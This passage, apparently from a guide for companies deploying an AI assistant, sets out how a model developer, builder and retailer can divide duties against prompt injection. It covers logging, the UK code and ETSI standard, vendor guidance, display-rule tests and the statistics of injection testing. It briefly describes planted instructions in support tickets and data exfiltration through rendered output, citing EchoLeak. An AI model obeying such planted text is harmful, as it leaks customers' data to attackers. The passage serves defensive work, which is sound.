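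In return, the model developer needs reports of failures in real products, and useful reports require good logs. David C advises builders to consider recording the model's full input and output as well as its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool requests may reveal one before it succeeds. But full logs collect private data in one place. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, recommend detailed logging and warn that the logs need protection. The builder could keep the full logs and send the model developer only the relevant exchange, with customers' details removed.

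### What official guidance asks of each party

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) covers many of these needs. The code is voluntary, but it separates requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). The European standards body ETSI kept almost the same provisions in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting standard.

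| Need | Who must meet it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of threats that developers can't resolve | Developers tell system operators, who tell users | Requirement |
| Notice of security updates | Developers | Requirement |
| Results of the developer's tests | Developers | Recommendation |
| Help with model changes, such as early access or fixed versions | Developers | Recommendation |
| Logs of system and user actions | System operators | Requirement |
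| A published policy for reporting flaws | Developers and system operators | Requirement |
| Safe display of the model's output | Nobody | No specific provision |

The warning about unresolved threats applies very well to planted instructions, and a builder could reasonably quote it to a model developer that shares too little. The rule on updates is less helpful because a new output format isn't a security update. A model developer could change the format without notice and still meet every requirement about updates. The builder would have to rely on the weaker recommendation about model changes or negotiate its own clause.

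The code's two main roles also don't separate the companies most likely to argue. A "developer" is anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, which covers both the model developer and the builder. A "system operator" is anyone responsible for deploying one, including a business that does this for others, so the builder could also be a system operator, along with the retailer. The builder and the retailer would then both have to keep logs, and each might assume the other was doing it. A contract that requires compliance with the code or the ETSI standard should therefore state which company has which role for each provision.

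Under the code, most information flows from developers to operators. Operators must keep logs, but no provision requires them to report back to the model developer, so the agreement has to add this duty as well.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise developers to apply controls wherever information enters or leaves a system, and advise vendors and operators to set out legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. This supports putting the division of responsibility in writing, but the agencies don't propose how to divide it. Their sections on deployment and operation are both addressed mainly to "vendors and operators", so they would not settle a dispute between the two.

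Guidance from AI companies is more precise about components. In a Google paper, Díaz and colleagues place the duty to clean output on "the rendering component" and tell builders to ask how their software checks web addresses and embedded content before display. This is the clearest published statement of a duty the UK code leaves out. But Shostack + Friends, a security blog, wanted the paper to be clearer about "who has to do what", as a shared-responsibility model would be. The criticism is fair, because assigning a duty to a component doesn't make anyone responsible for it until someone names the company that maintains the component.

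OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* guidance tells developers of ChatGPT plugins to assume that planted instructions will reach their servers, to request only the access they need, and to use ChatGPT's confirmation prompts for destructive actions. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* comes closer to dividing the work between OpenAI and its customers. Under it, OpenAI restricts by default what an app's display can load, and customers' administrators should watch for planted instructions and misleading displays when they use developer mode. OpenAI's part is strong because OpenAI controls the restriction. Administrators can do their part only with records of what the app read, displayed and did, so a customer should ask for those records before accepting the duty.

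### Checking the result

A builder can test a display rule against every listed combination of content type and display location. Eight kinds of content that a page might load and five places that display the output make 40 combinations, all of which a computer can test before each release. The test should watch for requests to outside addresses instead of searching the text for forbidden notation, because EchoLeak defeated that kind of search. The test covers only what is listed, so someone has to add each new display to the list.

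A model's behaviour can't be tested this way because nobody can list everything a stranger might write, so the builder can only test a sample. Suppose it runs 300 independent trials and the model never follows the planted text. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The builder can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If attackers then sent 5,000 similar tickets, a rate just under 1% would allow almost 50 attacks to succeed. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

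Even this calculation gives too low a limit if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the builder tried 30 different wordings ten times each, and each wording either always works or never does. The builder has then effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit rises to about 9.5%. Repeating each wording can't replace testing more wordings, but it is still worthwhile because the Australian agency and its partners warn that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts.

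Real attackers also refine their wordings until one works, rather than choosing them at random, and they may think of something the builder never tried. OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its own automated testing uncovered a new class of attack, which a clean result against older attacks would not have ruled out. The builder should use its sample to compare model versions and notice when one gets worse, and should set the assistant's permissions on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

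The companies should test the agreement as well as the software. CoSAI recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined incident, and tests of coordination with suppliers. A discussion won't reveal that nobody reads the security mailbox, so the retailer should also send a harmless report, labelled inside as a drill, and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can change the component. The report of the flaw in OpenAI's log page apparently took about two months to reach such a person.

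### Signs that a division is failing

If two companies own the same duty, each may leave it to the other. The retailer and the builder can check for this by filling in the table separately from memory and comparing their answers. Any cell where the names differ needs attention, even if the signed version is clear, because staff will act on what they remember.

A duty with no owner is harder to notice. A word like "shared" may hide it, and so may an assumption that someone else will handle it. Eykholt and colleagues found that the makers of one agent platform expected customers to add the safeguards. An unowned duty can also appear after release. If the builder starts emailing chat transcripts to customers, the product gains a fourth interface that has no column in the agreement.

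Sometimes the named owner has no power to change the component. If the builder has to ask the ticketing company before it can switch off the connector, the repair cell should not name the builder, regardless of the contract. The builder can test this by switching the connector off for a few minutes on a quiet morning.

A division of responsibility that was sound when the companies signed it can fail if someone later changes a default without telling them. An update to the display library might start loading outside images again, or the model developer might replace the model without changing the product's name. The UK code requires companies to reassess security risks whenever someone adds or changes a setting, but a company can't do this if it doesn't know about the change. The agreement should require whoever changes a default to tell the others first, and the builder should rerun its display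 tests after every library update as well as before its own releases.
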